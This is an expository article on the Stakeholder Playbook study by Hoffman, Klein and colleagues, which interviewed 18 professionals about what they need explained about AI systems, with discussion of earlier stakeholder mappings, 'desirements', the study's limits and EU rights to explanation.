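# Gary Klein and colleagues on who needs explanations of AI systems, and of what kind

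## Explainable AI and its audiences before the study

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to AI systems, or tools that engineers add to them, that are meant to show people how a system works or why it produced a particular output. People want these explanations for different reasons. Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning system to score loan applications, and the system recommends rejecting an applicant. The developer who built the system wants to know where its predictions are more and less certain in order to improve it. The loan officer handling the application wants to know whether this recommendation is justified. The applicant wants to know why the bank turned him down and what he could change to get a different answer next time. A regulator wants to know whether the system as a whole complies with the law.

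Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM Research (2019) used nearly this cast in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* to argue that no single method of explanation works best for everybody. They also make the usual distinction between local and global explanations. A local explanation covers why a system produced a particular output, which is what Bob wants to know. A global explanation covers how the system works in general, which is closer to what the regulator needs. The officer's question about Bob is local, but an officer who handles many files a day also needs a general sense of when the system goes wrong. Psychologists call a person's understanding of how a system works, and when it will fail, a mental model.

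By 2021 many XAI researchers believed that these people need different explanations, but far fewer had asked them what they needed. Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein, Mohammadreza Jalaeian and Connor Tate interviewed 18 professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems and used their answers to compile the Stakeholder Playbook, a table of explanation needs for nine groups.

### The authors, the funder and the two versions

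Hoffman led the work reported in *Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) and conducted the interviews. Klein and Mueller developed the initial concept and method, and Jalaeian and Tate helped with the analysis. Hoffman and Tate were at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Pensacola, Florida, Mueller at Michigan Technological University, Jalaeian at Ohio State University, and Klein at the company MacroCognition. Klein is a psychologist known for studying how experienced people make decisions. He, Hoffman and Beth Crandall had earlier written a handbook on cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for identifying the mental demands of a job. That background helps explain why the team interviewed people about their jobs, whereas a machine-learning group might have started from a list of algorithms.

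The money came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's toolkit. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the agency asked for techniques that would let "end users" understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage the new systems. End users are the people who work with the finished product, such as the loan officer in the bank.

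Plans for the XAI programme included psychology from early on. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the programme manager's briefing to prospective bidders, outlined one technical area for "explainable learners" and another for a psychological model of explanation. The programme that followed had a third area, for evaluating the new techniques on problems in data analysis and autonomy. Mueller, Hoffman and Klein worked on the psychology side, for which they and two co-authors produced a large review of the literature on explanation in 2019.

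The psychology still mostly concerned a single user, though. A progress update the following year, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), listed six questions for that user to ask the machine, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" The loan officer might ask all six, but someone deciding whether the bank should buy the system, or training forty officers to use it, would have other questions. Hoffman and colleagues describe XAI development at the time of their interviews as focused on end users, and they wanted to know whether anyone else needed different explanations.

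Hoffman, Klein and colleagues first reported the study in *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems*, a preprint dated 9 November 2021, the year the DARPA programme ended. They submitted the journal version to *Frontiers in Computer Science* in December 2022, and the journal accepted it in July 2023 and published it on 17 August. Mueller and Klein swapped places in the order of authors. The new title dropped "Playbook" and added "roles and stakeholders, desirements and challenges". The word "desirements" reflects a change of vocabulary between the two versions.

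### Earlier maps of who needs what

XAI researchers call the people who might want an explanation stakeholders, but they define the term differently. Hoffman and colleagues define a stakeholder as someone invested in an AI system, through supporting its development or having a vested interest in its success. Other writers include anyone the system's decisions affect. Bob clearly fits this wider definition, but does not obviously fit the narrower one.

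Hoffman and colleagues single out four earlier works as attempts to match groups of stakeholders to the explanations they need.

Another IBM team, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *TED*, named four groups: people who make decisions with a system's help, people whom the decisions affect, regulators, and builders. They ranked the groups by how much complexity each could handle, with builders at the top and affected people, such as loan applicants, at the bottom. They held that an explanation has to match the recipient's "complexity capability". Hoffman and colleagues call this an interesting speculation and point out that nobody analysed it. The list of groups was only a preamble to a technical proposal, the *TED* method, in which experts attach a reason, such as "insufficient salary", to every example in the training data so that the system learns to output a reason along with each decision.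 Hind and colleagues tried it on two synthetic datasets, one about tic-tac-toe and one about loan repayment. They measured how accurately the system reproduced the reasons it had learned from, which could not show whether a loan officer wanted those reasons.

In *Challenges for Transparency* (2017), Adrian Weller, of the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, lists eight types of transparency, sorted by purpose. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2019 version of this workshop paper. One type helps a developer debug a system; another lets a person see why it reached a particular decision, such as refusing credit, and challenge it. Unlike the other three classifications, Weller's distinguishes the audience for an explanation from its beneficiary. If an explanation makes a customer comfortable enough to keep using a product, the customer is the audience, but the company that deployed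 the product benefits. To show how little content such an explanation may need, Weller describes a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue for a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time with no reason given, 94% with a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and 93% with an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

The 2023 article omits some of this. Hoffman and colleagues summarise Weller as holding that members of the public need to feel comfortable so that they can keep using AI. In the 2017 list, it is the deployer who wants people to feel comfortable so that they keep using a system, and Weller treats this as a possible route to manipulation. A bank that relied on the summary might reassure Bob when it should inform him.

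Arya and colleagues were the most specific about what explanation each person would get. Their toolkit, AI Explainability 360, contains eight algorithms and a short decision tree of questions for matching one to a person's need. A loan officer who wants to check the approval of an applicant called Alice is given an algorithm that finds similar applicants the bank approved earlier. Bob, a rejected applicant, is given a contrastive method, which looks for the smallest set of features in his profile that is enough for a rejection, and for the features that would have to be absent for the rejection to stand. A bank executive, who wants to understand the bank's decisions in general, is given a second, simpler model that approximates the first. IBM also put up a web demonstration with separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. The toolkit is concrete and useful as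 engineering, but Arya and colleagues write as if the officer and Bob were choosing methods for themselves. They concede that a data scientist would usually choose with the other person's needs in mind, which requires the data scientist to know what those needs are.

The broadest of the four is a literature review by Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, which drew a list of "desiderata" from more than 100 publications. Desiderata is their word for the interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands that people have regarding a system. The review pairs each one, such as fairness or usability, with the class of stakeholder most likely to hold it. Hoffman and colleagues report the result as 28 requirements mapped onto four groups: users, developers, regulators and affected parties. The preprint of the review has 29 desiderata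 and five classes, the fifth being deployers, which in the loan case means the bank. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) still uses the five classes to discuss the European Union's AI Act.

Applied to the loan system, the four maps come out roughly like this:

| | Hind and colleagues | Weller | Arya and colleagues | Langer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the system works as expected; how to diagnose and improve it | What works well or badly, and why | Where the model is more or less confident | Accuracy, debugability, verification |
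| Loan officer | Grounds for confidence; insight for later decisions | A sense of what the system might do in unforeseen cases | Similar past applicants, as a check | Usability, well-calibrated trust |
| Rejected applicant | Whether the treatment was fair; what to change | Why this decision, so as to challenge it | Main reasons; how to reverse the decision | Fairness, informed consent |
| Regulator | Assurance that decisions are safe and fair | The detailed trail behind one decision | Behaviour of the whole system | Accountability, transparency |

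In most rows the sources agree well enough, and a reader could have guessed much of the content. They differ on the regulator. Arya and colleagues have the regulator looking at the behaviour of the whole system, which is global. Weller has an expert, "perhaps a regulator", tracing a single decision step by step after something has gone wrong, and classes that as mainly local. Both sound right, since a regulator may well examine the whole system and later trace one decision after a complaint. Reasoning about what regulators are like won't settle how often each happens, or which a developer should build for first.

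Hoffman and colleagues make more or less this complaint in the 2021 preprint. They grant that most of the mappings "seem reasonable" but object that they have been "largely speculative". The works themselves support this objection. Langer and colleagues say that where a publication did not name a class of stakeholder, they supplied one by "mostly common-sense" mappings. They also say that most of their sources only claim that XAI can satisfy a given desideratum, while a minority offer evidence, and they too wanted more empirical work.

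Hoffman and colleagues credit a few contemporaries with having consulted practitioners, through a focus group of developers and users, a survey of data scientists, a study of user-experience professionals, and a workshop that drew on industry, academia, law and policy. Others had begun to doubt the categories themselves, and *Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) offered a framework that separates what people know from what they need to have explained. Few studies had talked at length with people in several lines of work about what they needed to understand and why.

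### Desirements

In 2021, Hoffman and colleagues described the earlier mappings as "explanation requirements", a term engineers would find problematic because, in their field, a requirement is something a team can build to and then test. For the loan system, such a requirement might read: "For every rejection, the officer's screen must list the three factors that lowered the score most, within two seconds."

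A loan officer might say in an interview, "I wish I could tell when an application is so unusual that I shouldn't lean on the score." That isn't specific enough to build. It could lead to a warning flag on the screen, a display of the most similar past applicants (left blank if there are none), or a direct line to the data team. Someone has to work out which of these would help before writing a requirement.

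The officer's wish is what Hoffman and colleagues call a desirement, a capability that a worker wishes for and believes would improve the work. They say that desirements point to design problems and suggest paths toward a solution, but do not solve the problems themselves.

The term "desirements" came out of arguments about how governments and companies buy technology. Hoffman and colleagues trace it to Hoffman and Elm (2006), *HCC Implications for the Procurement Process* (HCC is human-centred computing). Using a weather information system at the US National Weather Service as their example, Hoffman and Elm argued that focusing on short-term cost and neglecting a system's users always causes problems later, and that these problems affect users much more than technologists or project managers. This concern may explain why they wanted a term for what users wish for before anyone has worked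 out the cost. Hoffman and McCloskey (2013), in *Envisioning Desirements*, expanded on the distinction and set out a method for eliciting desirements from people during the development of intelligent systems.

Hoffman and colleagues say only that desirements are "somewhat different" from what Langer and colleagues call desiderata. Going by the definitions, the main difference seems to be that a desirement comes from a worker talking about the work, while a desideratum can belong to anybody, including Bob, and can come from a researcher's reading of the literature. The strength of desirements is that they are tied to real experience, but this also excludes some people who need explanations. Bob does no work with the loan system, so he has no desirements in this strict sense, however much he wants an explanation. The definition also requires only that the worker believe the capability would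 help. The loan officer could be wrong about that, and it would take a trial of the finished feature to find out.

In the 2023 journal article, Hoffman and colleagues adopt the term "desirements" because, they say, the explanation requirements in the literature are nowhere near statements an engineer could build from. The change of wording since 2021 was therefore a concession as well as a clarification. XAITK's *Stakeholder Playbook* page still describes the table as a list of "Explanation Requirements", and the phrase also appears occasionally in the 2023 article.

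## The interviews and the Stakeholder Playbook

Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals, 16 men and two women. All were in mid-career or later and had postgraduate degrees. Some had served in the military. Others were scientists in government or industry, or independent consultants. The researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts and did not pay them.

Going by the article's table, 12 of the 18 participants knew defence systems: ten had experience of command-and-control, battle-management, tactical-radio or intelligence systems, one of drone control and one of mission planning. Another participant's experience was of dictation software and spam filters. Nobody listed a system for lending, hiring or medical diagnosis. The emphasis on defence makes sense because DARPA funded the study, but applying the results to a bank, for example, would be extrapolation.

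### Seven questions

Each interview began with a short talk about what "AI" means, and another about the idea that different stakeholders might need different explanations. The interviewer used the second talk to settle which role or roles ("hats") the participant was comfortable speaking for. Then came seven planned questions, in substance these:

1. Does your organisation use any AI systems?
2. Do you rely on one to do your job?
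3. If so, how did anyone explain to you how it works?
4. Would knowing more about how AI systems work help you use them, and do you want to?
5. What do you feel you need to know about an AI system?
6. What do you need to know to carry out your responsibilities properly?
7. Have you had experiences with AI where more knowledge would have helped?

The interviewer adapted the wording to each participant's role, for instance asking lawyers about legal issues and asking developers, integrators and programme managers what they needed to know to buy a system or manage its development. When someone mentioned a particular experience, the interviewer asked for more detail, as is usual in cognitive task analysis. The interviews lasted between 15 and 50 minutes and averaged 23, for a total of about seven hours. Participants could read their transcripts afterwards and remove anything they wanted.

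### From statements to a table

The team sorted the statements by the topic of the question and again by the speaker's role. They drew on grounded theory, a tradition in social science in which researchers develop categories from what people say instead of fixing them beforehand. They arrived at five themes:

- what people want to make sense of, and the difficulties this creates for whoever is explaining
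- the difficulties of self-explanation, the effort by which a person builds a mental model by testing, comparing and asking
- the difficulties of explaining AI systems to other people
- trust and reliance
- problems of design and procurement

They also noticed that the statements were of three kinds, and this distinction gave the Playbook its format. Some were desirements. Others were access requirements, meaning a person, document or system function that someone must be able to reach to understand the AI, such as a phone line from the loan officer to the data team. The rest were cautions, which warn designers about what a group may or may not need.

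The finished Playbook has 60 entries, not counting one that appears twice: 36 desirements, 19 access requirements and five cautions. In condensed form:

| Group | Wants explained | Needs to reach | Cautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisprudence | Biases, assumptions and limits; the features the system relies on; enough to explain the system and its benefits to clients | Trusted engineers and mathematicians; experienced practitioners; a short background on the technology | – |
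| Contracting and procurement | How the system works overall; its training data and their fit with the data in use; biases, limits, data quality | Trusted engineers, practitioners and vendors; technical detail, for leads with the background | – |
| Programme managers and team leads | How it works overall; the data it takes in; strengths and weaknesses; how it will fit with other systems | Engineers, practitioners and vendors; discussions between developers and management | Some need the algorithms in detail |
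| Developers | When more data stops being worth having | Realistic use cases; a way to change inputs and watch outputs | – |
| System integrators | Technical detail "under the hood" | Trusted software developers | – |
| Trainers | Edge cases; enough to teach the system to others | – | – |
| System evaluators | How inputs relate to outputs; trade-offs in operation; what to measure and how to test it | The designer; developers, when something bizarre happens; experienced and prospective users | Not all need the algorithms |
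| Policy makers | How it works overall; weaknesses and biases; demonstrations on varied inputs, including edge cases | – | – |
| End-users and adopters | How it works overall and why it gave a particular output; the data; costs and benefits of rival tools; troubleshooting | Developers; freedom to explore by "poking around" | Some don't care how it works; many want better explanations than they get; explanation has to continue as conditions change |

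The length of a row in the Playbook is a poor guide to how many participants held that role. Five participants list system or software development among their roles, yet the developers' row has three entries, against 11 for end-users. Developers may need less explanation because they can inspect the system themselves. The interviewer's adapted questions may also have contributed, since a developer's comments about buying a system would go in another stakeholder's row.

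At least one interview answer can be traced to the table. A participant whose listed roles are strategic planning and system evaluation wanted to know what data had trained the model, whether the model suited the data it would be used on, and how far it applied to the particular question. The participant also wanted help visualising the data to see where they might be inadequate. The first three wishes appear nearly word for word under procurement, and the last appears under end-users. The entries in a row therefore did not necessarily come from people who do that job, although other participants may have said the same things, and a buyer could sensibly want the information listed under procurement.

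### Trainers, buyers and users

The trainer is the clearest example of someone who needs an explanation in order to pass it on. The trainer's row has three entries, and two of them concern edge cases, which are situations near or beyond the limits of what engineers trained or designed the system to handle. Suppose a trainer at the bank has to prepare loan officers to use the scoring system. An account of how the model weighs income and debt would help her a little, but she would learn more from a collection of awkward applications, say from a recent immigrant with no local credit history or a farmer whose whole income arrives in September, along with what the system did with each. She could then teach the officers to recognise when an application is near the system's limits, before the score goes wrong. Hoffman and colleagues give the real example of machine translation, where people who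 know that systems often get idioms and colloquialisms wrong can anticipate the errors.

The article's table of roles lists no participant as a trainer, so this row may rest on what people in other jobs said about trainers. They could still be right, since someone who has sat through bad training can have a good idea of what was missing, but such comments are weaker evidence than a trainer's own account of preparing a course.

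Procurement staff come to the system before it has made any decisions for them, which is probably why everything in their row is global. Their main worry is the data. If the vendor trained the model on city mortgage applicants and the bank wants to score small loans to rural customers, even an excellent system could be the wrong purchase. The row separates several checks that a buyer might treat as one: what the training data were, whether the model suits the data it will receive in operation, whether it can answer the buyer's particular question, and whether anyone has maintained the quality of the data. A model built to predict default within a year, for example, may be of little use for deciding how much a customer can afford to borrow. The buyer also needs "trusted vendors" who do not "dumb things down". This is an odd requirement to put in a guide for developers, who cannot build trust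 into a system, though they can write documentation that a vendor's salesman would find hard to oversimplify.

The end-user's row is the longest and the only one that mentions local explanations by name. End-users want both local and global explanations, at a level between the superficial and the technical, and help with troubleshooting and maintenance. Its cautions are that end-users sometimes do not care how the system works and that they often want better explanations than they get. Both can be true of different loan officers, or of the same officer at different times, but a designer using the row as a specification cannot tell from it which case applies. The row also combines users with "adopters", who choose the tool, although a cost-benefit comparison of rival products matters a good deal to someone choosing and hardly at all to an officer whose employer has already chosen.

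The distinction between desirements and access requirements is also unclear. A corpus of realistic use cases is an access requirement for developers and a corpus of edge cases is a desirement for trainers, but both are collections of examples that someone else has to compile.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

Before answering any questions, participants had heard twice that roles matter. They read in the consent form that people sometimes call AI systems "black boxes", and that the research would help tailor explanations "depending on the individual's role, responsibilities and needs". The interviewer then raised the same idea in conversation. A cooperative person who has heard this will tend to come up with something their role needs.

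This framing harmed some findings more than others. It pushed people towards asking for explanations and towards needs specific to their roles, so results that went the other way, such as the indifference of about half the participants, are hard to attribute to it. All but one participant raised trust, but Hoffman and colleagues call this unsurprising because the consent form mentioned it. The questions may also have influenced the answers in a way that Hoffman and colleagues do not discuss. Participants talked more about global understanding than about local explanations, perhaps partly because the questions were about how AI systems work and what people need to know about them, and none was about a particular output that had puzzled someone.

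Hoffman did all the interviews and adjusted the wording as he went. He and his co-authors recruited participants through their own networks, which would tend to bring in people who already think about AI in terms of human factors. One participant had a background in human factors, and three others had moved into the related field of cognitive systems engineering.

Klein and colleagues say they used their own judgement to sort the statements into themes and role clusters. They expect that other people would find other themes, but also "considerable concurrence" among those versed in this kind of analysis. They could easily have checked this by having two people sort the same statements independently and counting how often they agreed. They report no such figure. Many qualitative researchers see their job as interpretation and do without one, which is reasonable when the product is an interpretation.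 But the Playbook assigns needs to groups for engineers to act on, so it would be good to know whether a second reader would have put the same entries in the same rows. Readers can ask the authors for a supplement of sorted quotations and judge for themselves.

The article also contains small slips. It cites a "P19" in a study with 18 participants, counts eleven participants beside a list of ten, and says the interviews were limited to what people could answer "in about an hour", when the longest took 50 minutes. None of these changes a conclusion, but they are a reason to treat the exact counts with some caution.

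Hoffman and colleagues answer the criticism that their sample was small by pointing to the participants' seniority, advanced degrees and experience with a variety of systems, and to the depth of the conversations compared with rating scales or questionnaires. They call the Playbook "a first pass" and want more interviews covering all the roles. The point about experience is fair, because someone who has watched several AI systems fail in use has more to say than a student in a laboratory. But the participants' backgrounds also limit how widely the results apply, since most loan officers do not have a postgraduate degree and a background in defence technology. The point about depth is harder to accept. The interviews went deeper than a questionnaire, but they averaged 23 minutes for seven questions, which leaves little more than three minutes each even if the preliminaries took no time.

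Klein and colleagues also concede that the Playbook mixes needs for explanations with needs that arise with any AI system. For example, a trainer has to teach people how a system fails whether or not the system generates explanations. They answer that systems without automatic explanations still come with manuals and training materials, and that the Playbook's entries apply to those too. This seems right, and it arguably makes the Playbook more useful, though less specific to XAI.

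### The missing row

The Playbook leaves out people who are subject to an AI system's decisions, such as patients, job candidates, and Bob, the rejected loan applicant. It does so although Klein and colleagues repeatedly mention "affected parties" in their literature review and themselves suggest adding rights advocates and guardians to the usual lists of stakeholders. The Playbook also has no row for regulators, who feature in the review too.

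Bob is missing because the team asked people about their work with AI, and he does none. His absence shows in the results. Hoffman and colleagues note that informed consent, which Langer and colleagues had linked to affected people, never came up in the interviews. Lawyers come closest to standing in for Bob because they want to be able to explain a system to clients, but the bank could just as well be the client.

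This boundary is defensible for a study of workers. But a design team that uses the Playbook as a checklist could work through all nine rows for a loan system without considering the applicant.

Some interview evidence from outside the workplace now exists. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) interviewed 26 people, including pedestrians, drivers, first responders, legal experts and AI developers. The interviews concerned a series of real crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. Patel grouped people's questions by what the system had been doing at the time: perceiving the road, steering and braking, or warning the driver and handing back control. A further category covered how the designers had built and trained the system. Patel translated the questions into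 requirements for XAI models and concluded that technical accuracy is necessary but not enough, and that an explanation's adequacy depends mainly on the recipient's context and how they intend to use the information.

Patel shows that interviewers can get usable answers from people who have never worked with the system. A pedestrian, for example, can ask why the car failed to see a parked fire engine. The interviews were also a first test of Patel's framework for generating requirements, and others would judge it more strictly than its designer would. People like the pedestrian share a road with the system and worry about what it might do, whereas Bob already has a decision against him and may want to contest it.

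### What the law gives an affected person

Hoffman and colleagues open their article by saying that the idea of AI that explains itself to end-users came partly from the European Union's "right to an explanation". That right belongs to people like Bob rather than to end-users, and it has expanded considerably since the interviews.

The older source is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 15 entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years a bank could hope to avoid both by having an employee sign off on each decision. The Court of Justice made this much harder in December 2023 with its *SCHUFA* ruling on a German credit agency. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner's legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten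 zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (2025), the Court held that producing a credit score automatically can itself fall under Article 22 if the lender's decision depends decisively on the score. So if Bob's loan officer nearly always follows the score, her involvement no longer takes his case outside Article 22.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how much the result would have changed with different data might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. The first option is close to the contrastive explanation that Arya and colleagues had chosen for Bob. A company that claims trade secrets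 must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right against the deployer, in this case the bank. It covers decisions the deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes they harm his health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so Bob could demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, which raises the question of what it adds after *SCHUFA*. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that legislators must have intended something wider than Article 22, and that Article 86 in principle covers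 any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the decision. On that reading, it would protect Bob even if the officer had weighed the score against other evidence.

It is less clear whether Bob can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so on a plain reading it has applied since August. But it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and those rules were postponed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out. The Act also still exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore argue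 that Article 86 does not cover a scoring system it bought in 2025 and has not changed since. Until a court decides this, Bob's safer claim is under the GDPR.

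## What interviewees wanted, and why roles replaced stakeholder groups

Much early XAI research was based on a four-step model in which the system generates an explanation, the user receives it, the user understands it, and performance improves. Hoffman and colleagues call this "spoon feeding" and consider it incomplete. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the model was useful in the DARPA programme, where evaluators could check whether the explanation met general standards such as brevity, whether users found it satisfying, whether they understood it, and whether their work improved.

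The model leaves out how people get from receiving an explanation to understanding the system. Suppose the bank's loan officer reads that a short credit history lowered an applicant's score. She may believe this without understanding the system any better. She learns more if she remembers another applicant with a short history who passed, looks for the difference between the two, and tests her guess on a third. This is self-explanation, and Hoffman and colleagues think people do it even when they are given a good explanation.

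### How P6 worked systems out

The fullest description comes from P6, a participant who used analytical tools and sometimes had to explain the results to someone like a commander. P6 had seen two kinds of explanation. One listed the variables without showing how they led to the answer, and the other was too technical to be useful. So P6 would "poke around", changing one input and then another to see what affected the result, a crude form of sensitivity analysis. P6 also did a separate analysis and compared its answer with the tool's. If the tool still made no sense, P6 did not use it.

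Varying the inputs shows what a tool responds to, while the separate analysis tests whether its answer is good. Both can mislead. If the loan system penalises a short credit history only when the loan is large, an officer who varies the history on a small loan will see no change and may conclude that history doesn't matter. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, warn of the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overrate their understanding of complex things. Their warning is about users who receive more explanatory material, but experimenting with inputs could presumably have the same effect.

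P6 also bypassed the salesmen and sat beside the tool's developer, asking "dumb questions" and going slowly through examples. P6 admitted that many people can't do this.

Hoffman and colleagues draw on earlier research into how people explain things to each other. In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) used 73 archived cases to develop a model of local explaining, for when a device does something surprising, and a model of global explaining. In their description, the explainer considers what the learner already knows and checks whether the learner is satisfied, whereas the four-step model has no such check.

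The two kinds of explaining also overlap in practice. According to Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, many of the global explanations in those cases included particular instances, and many local ones included a generalisation. P10, a developer, likewise said in the interviews that enough specific examples persuaded him that a general explanation existed. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Alam (2020) with a simulated diagnosis system. Local justifications improved people's immediate satisfaction, while global explanations affected their final judgements of how well they understood. A designer who offers only one kind may therefore miss something, although people's judgements of their own understanding don't test how well they actually understand.

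This evidence does not show that people would rather explore a system than read a good explanation of it. Hoffman and colleagues say that poor explanations often trigger self-explanation. If so, better explanations might reduce the need for it. P6 praised explanations that were prepared in advance and not tailored to P6, recalling that a stranger on YouTube had explained complicated topics better than anyone else ever had. To find out whether people explore systems by preference or necessity, researchers would have to give one group of users a good prepared explanation and another group a system they could manipulate, and then test what each had learned.

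### Checking the counts

Hoffman and colleagues attach participant numbers to many of their findings, so it is possible to check the totals.

| Finding | Total in the text | Participants listed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not care, or do not need to know, how the AI works | "often" | 4 (P2, 5, 8, 10) |
| Explicitly want explanations of how it works | 3 | 3 (P9, 11, 15) |
| Found the explanations they got pitched at the wrong level | 5 | 5 (P6, 9, 11, 13, 15) |
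| Sometimes want detailed technical explanations | "some" | 6 (P1, 4, 6, 12, 14, 15) |
| Say that they or others need to get at technical detail | 11 | 10 (P4–6, 10, 12–15, 17, 18) |
| Say that they or others are motivated to work out how it works | "half" | 8 (P3, 4, 6, 7, 12, 13, 15, 17) |
| Want to know about the data, or see more inputs and outputs | none | 11 in one passage, 12 in another |
| Turn to other people or outside sources | "many" | 12 (P4, 6, 7, 9–17) |
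| Speak of other people's need to understand | none | 13 (P1–7, 10, 12–15, 18) |

The abstract says that only about half of the interviewees always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The table omits this figure, although it is the best known, because no list supports it. The discussion goes further and describes the other half as indifferent or uninterested. But three participants explicitly wanted explanations of how the AI works, four said they didn't care or didn't need to know, and the other 11 said neither.

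The closest figure to half comes from the last interview question, which asked whether more knowledge would have helped in the past. Eight identifiable participants said yes with varying conviction, as did an unidentifiable "P19". But someone can wish they had known more without wanting an explanation from a machine, and P17, who is not among the eight, had sought out explanations face to face.

A few clear cases of indifference are enough to refute the assumption Hoffman and colleagues were testing, that everyone needs explanations, but they can't show how common indifference is. Two of the four interviewees labelled indifferent also wanted more than that label suggests. P10 said that more knowledge would have helped, and P8 recalled times of not knowing much about what an AI was doing.

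The evidence that interviewees wanted technical detail is weaker. P12 is listed among those who say such detail is unnecessary, those who sometimes want it, and those who say people need access to it. In the interview, P12 expressed little interest in the details of algorithms and recalled no situation that required understanding one. The lists are compatible only because several of them include what participants said about other people. So the ten participants in the table think that someone, in some circumstances, needs technical detail. P6 and a few others clearly wanted it for themselves, but the total number who did is unknown.

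The evidence for interest in the data is stronger. The two lists differ only over P15, and both show a clear majority. However, the category is broad, covering both people who wanted to know about the training data and people who wanted to see the system run on more scenarios. The article is also inconsistent. According to one heading, people are "as likely" to need to know about the data as about the AI, but according to the text beneath it, they asked about the data more often. Even so, *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) cites this study and three others for the finding that people want to understand the input data as well as the model. The finding makes sense, since a loan officer can judge whether the training data resemble her own applicants but cannot judge the weights in a neural network.

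The abstract also says that people need to know how a system fails and misleads as much as they need to know how it works. The evidence consists of remarks such as P11's complaint that companies would not discuss the limitations of their products, and P7's view that everyone would worry about the cases where a system reaches the limits of its data. These are good reasons to explain failures, but they don't show how this need compares with others, and no count supports "as much as".

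Interviewees' reliance on people they trust is among the firmest findings. Twelve participants described turning to others or to outside sources, and P16 said that it "comes down to how much faith you have in the individual" behind the system. Hoffman and colleagues add that trust in a vendor can replace exploring the system oneself. This is a little at odds with self-explanation, because a person who relies on a trusted engineer may never build much of a mental model. P7 never fully understood one system but had worked with it long enough to trust it.

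Thirteen participants spoke of other people's need to understand, and fewer affirmed a need of their own. The article doesn't give a total for the narrower group who had to explain a system to somebody else. P6 clearly had to. Another participant had to understand a system in order to design usability tests for its operators, but the article attributes this remark to P17 in one place and P14 in another. The evidence supports little more than the abstract's wording, "some stakeholders".

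### From groups to roles

The interviews began with stakeholder groups, but most participants did not fit neatly into one. All but two of the 18 had experience of more than one role, and the article later says that every one of them wore at least two "hats". Four described themselves as end-users although their main job was something else. These figures include past jobs, so they partly reflect the seniority of the sample. A loan officer in her first year may well have one role, but ten years later she might score applications, train recruits and advise on which system to buy next. She might want to know why a particular score is low when she is assessing an application, and want twenty awkward cases when she is preparing a class.

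Interviewees also adopted the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles they did not hold. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) treats this as the main lesson of the interviews.

Hoffman and colleagues also describe role clusters, which are groups of roles whose holders want the same things explained. Legal and contracting professionals may need similar explanations, and both may know little computer science. End-users and policy analysts may both need to see edge cases. At one point the article says that different roles do not need different explanations. Elsewhere it says that the idea is true "only to a limited extent", which is the better summary because the Playbook records many differences.

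These observations support two conclusions. A single explanation for everyone fails because people want different things, and no one document will suit both P6 and someone who doesn't care how the system works. One fixed explanation per group also fails, because people within a group differ and the same person's needs change with the task. The clusters are not further evidence for this second conclusion, because if lawyers and contracting staff want the same explanation, a designer can still give each group one fixed explanation and will have fewer to write.

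Hoffman and colleagues call roles the critical determiners of what a person needs explained, but they also cite people's capabilities, immediate goals, cognitive styles and access to trusted developers when they try to reconcile their conflicting results. Two loan officers doing the same task on the same day could differ in all of these, so one explanation per role may not work. The Playbook still has a row for each stakeholder group, with a note that readers should think in terms of roles. The clusters are in the supplement.

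Other researchers now largely assume that no single explanation suits everyone. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calls a universally preferable explanation unlikely, and *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) describes explanation needs as highly individual, though it says groups often differ too. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) illustrates variation within a group with a senior developer who may understand low-level metrics that would confuse a new member of the same team. All three rely on earlier literature for these points, so they show agreement more than they add evidence. *Explanation Navigator* also warns that giving a second explanation to a user who misunderstood the first may answer the user's next question without correcting the misunderstanding.

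### Other people's interviews

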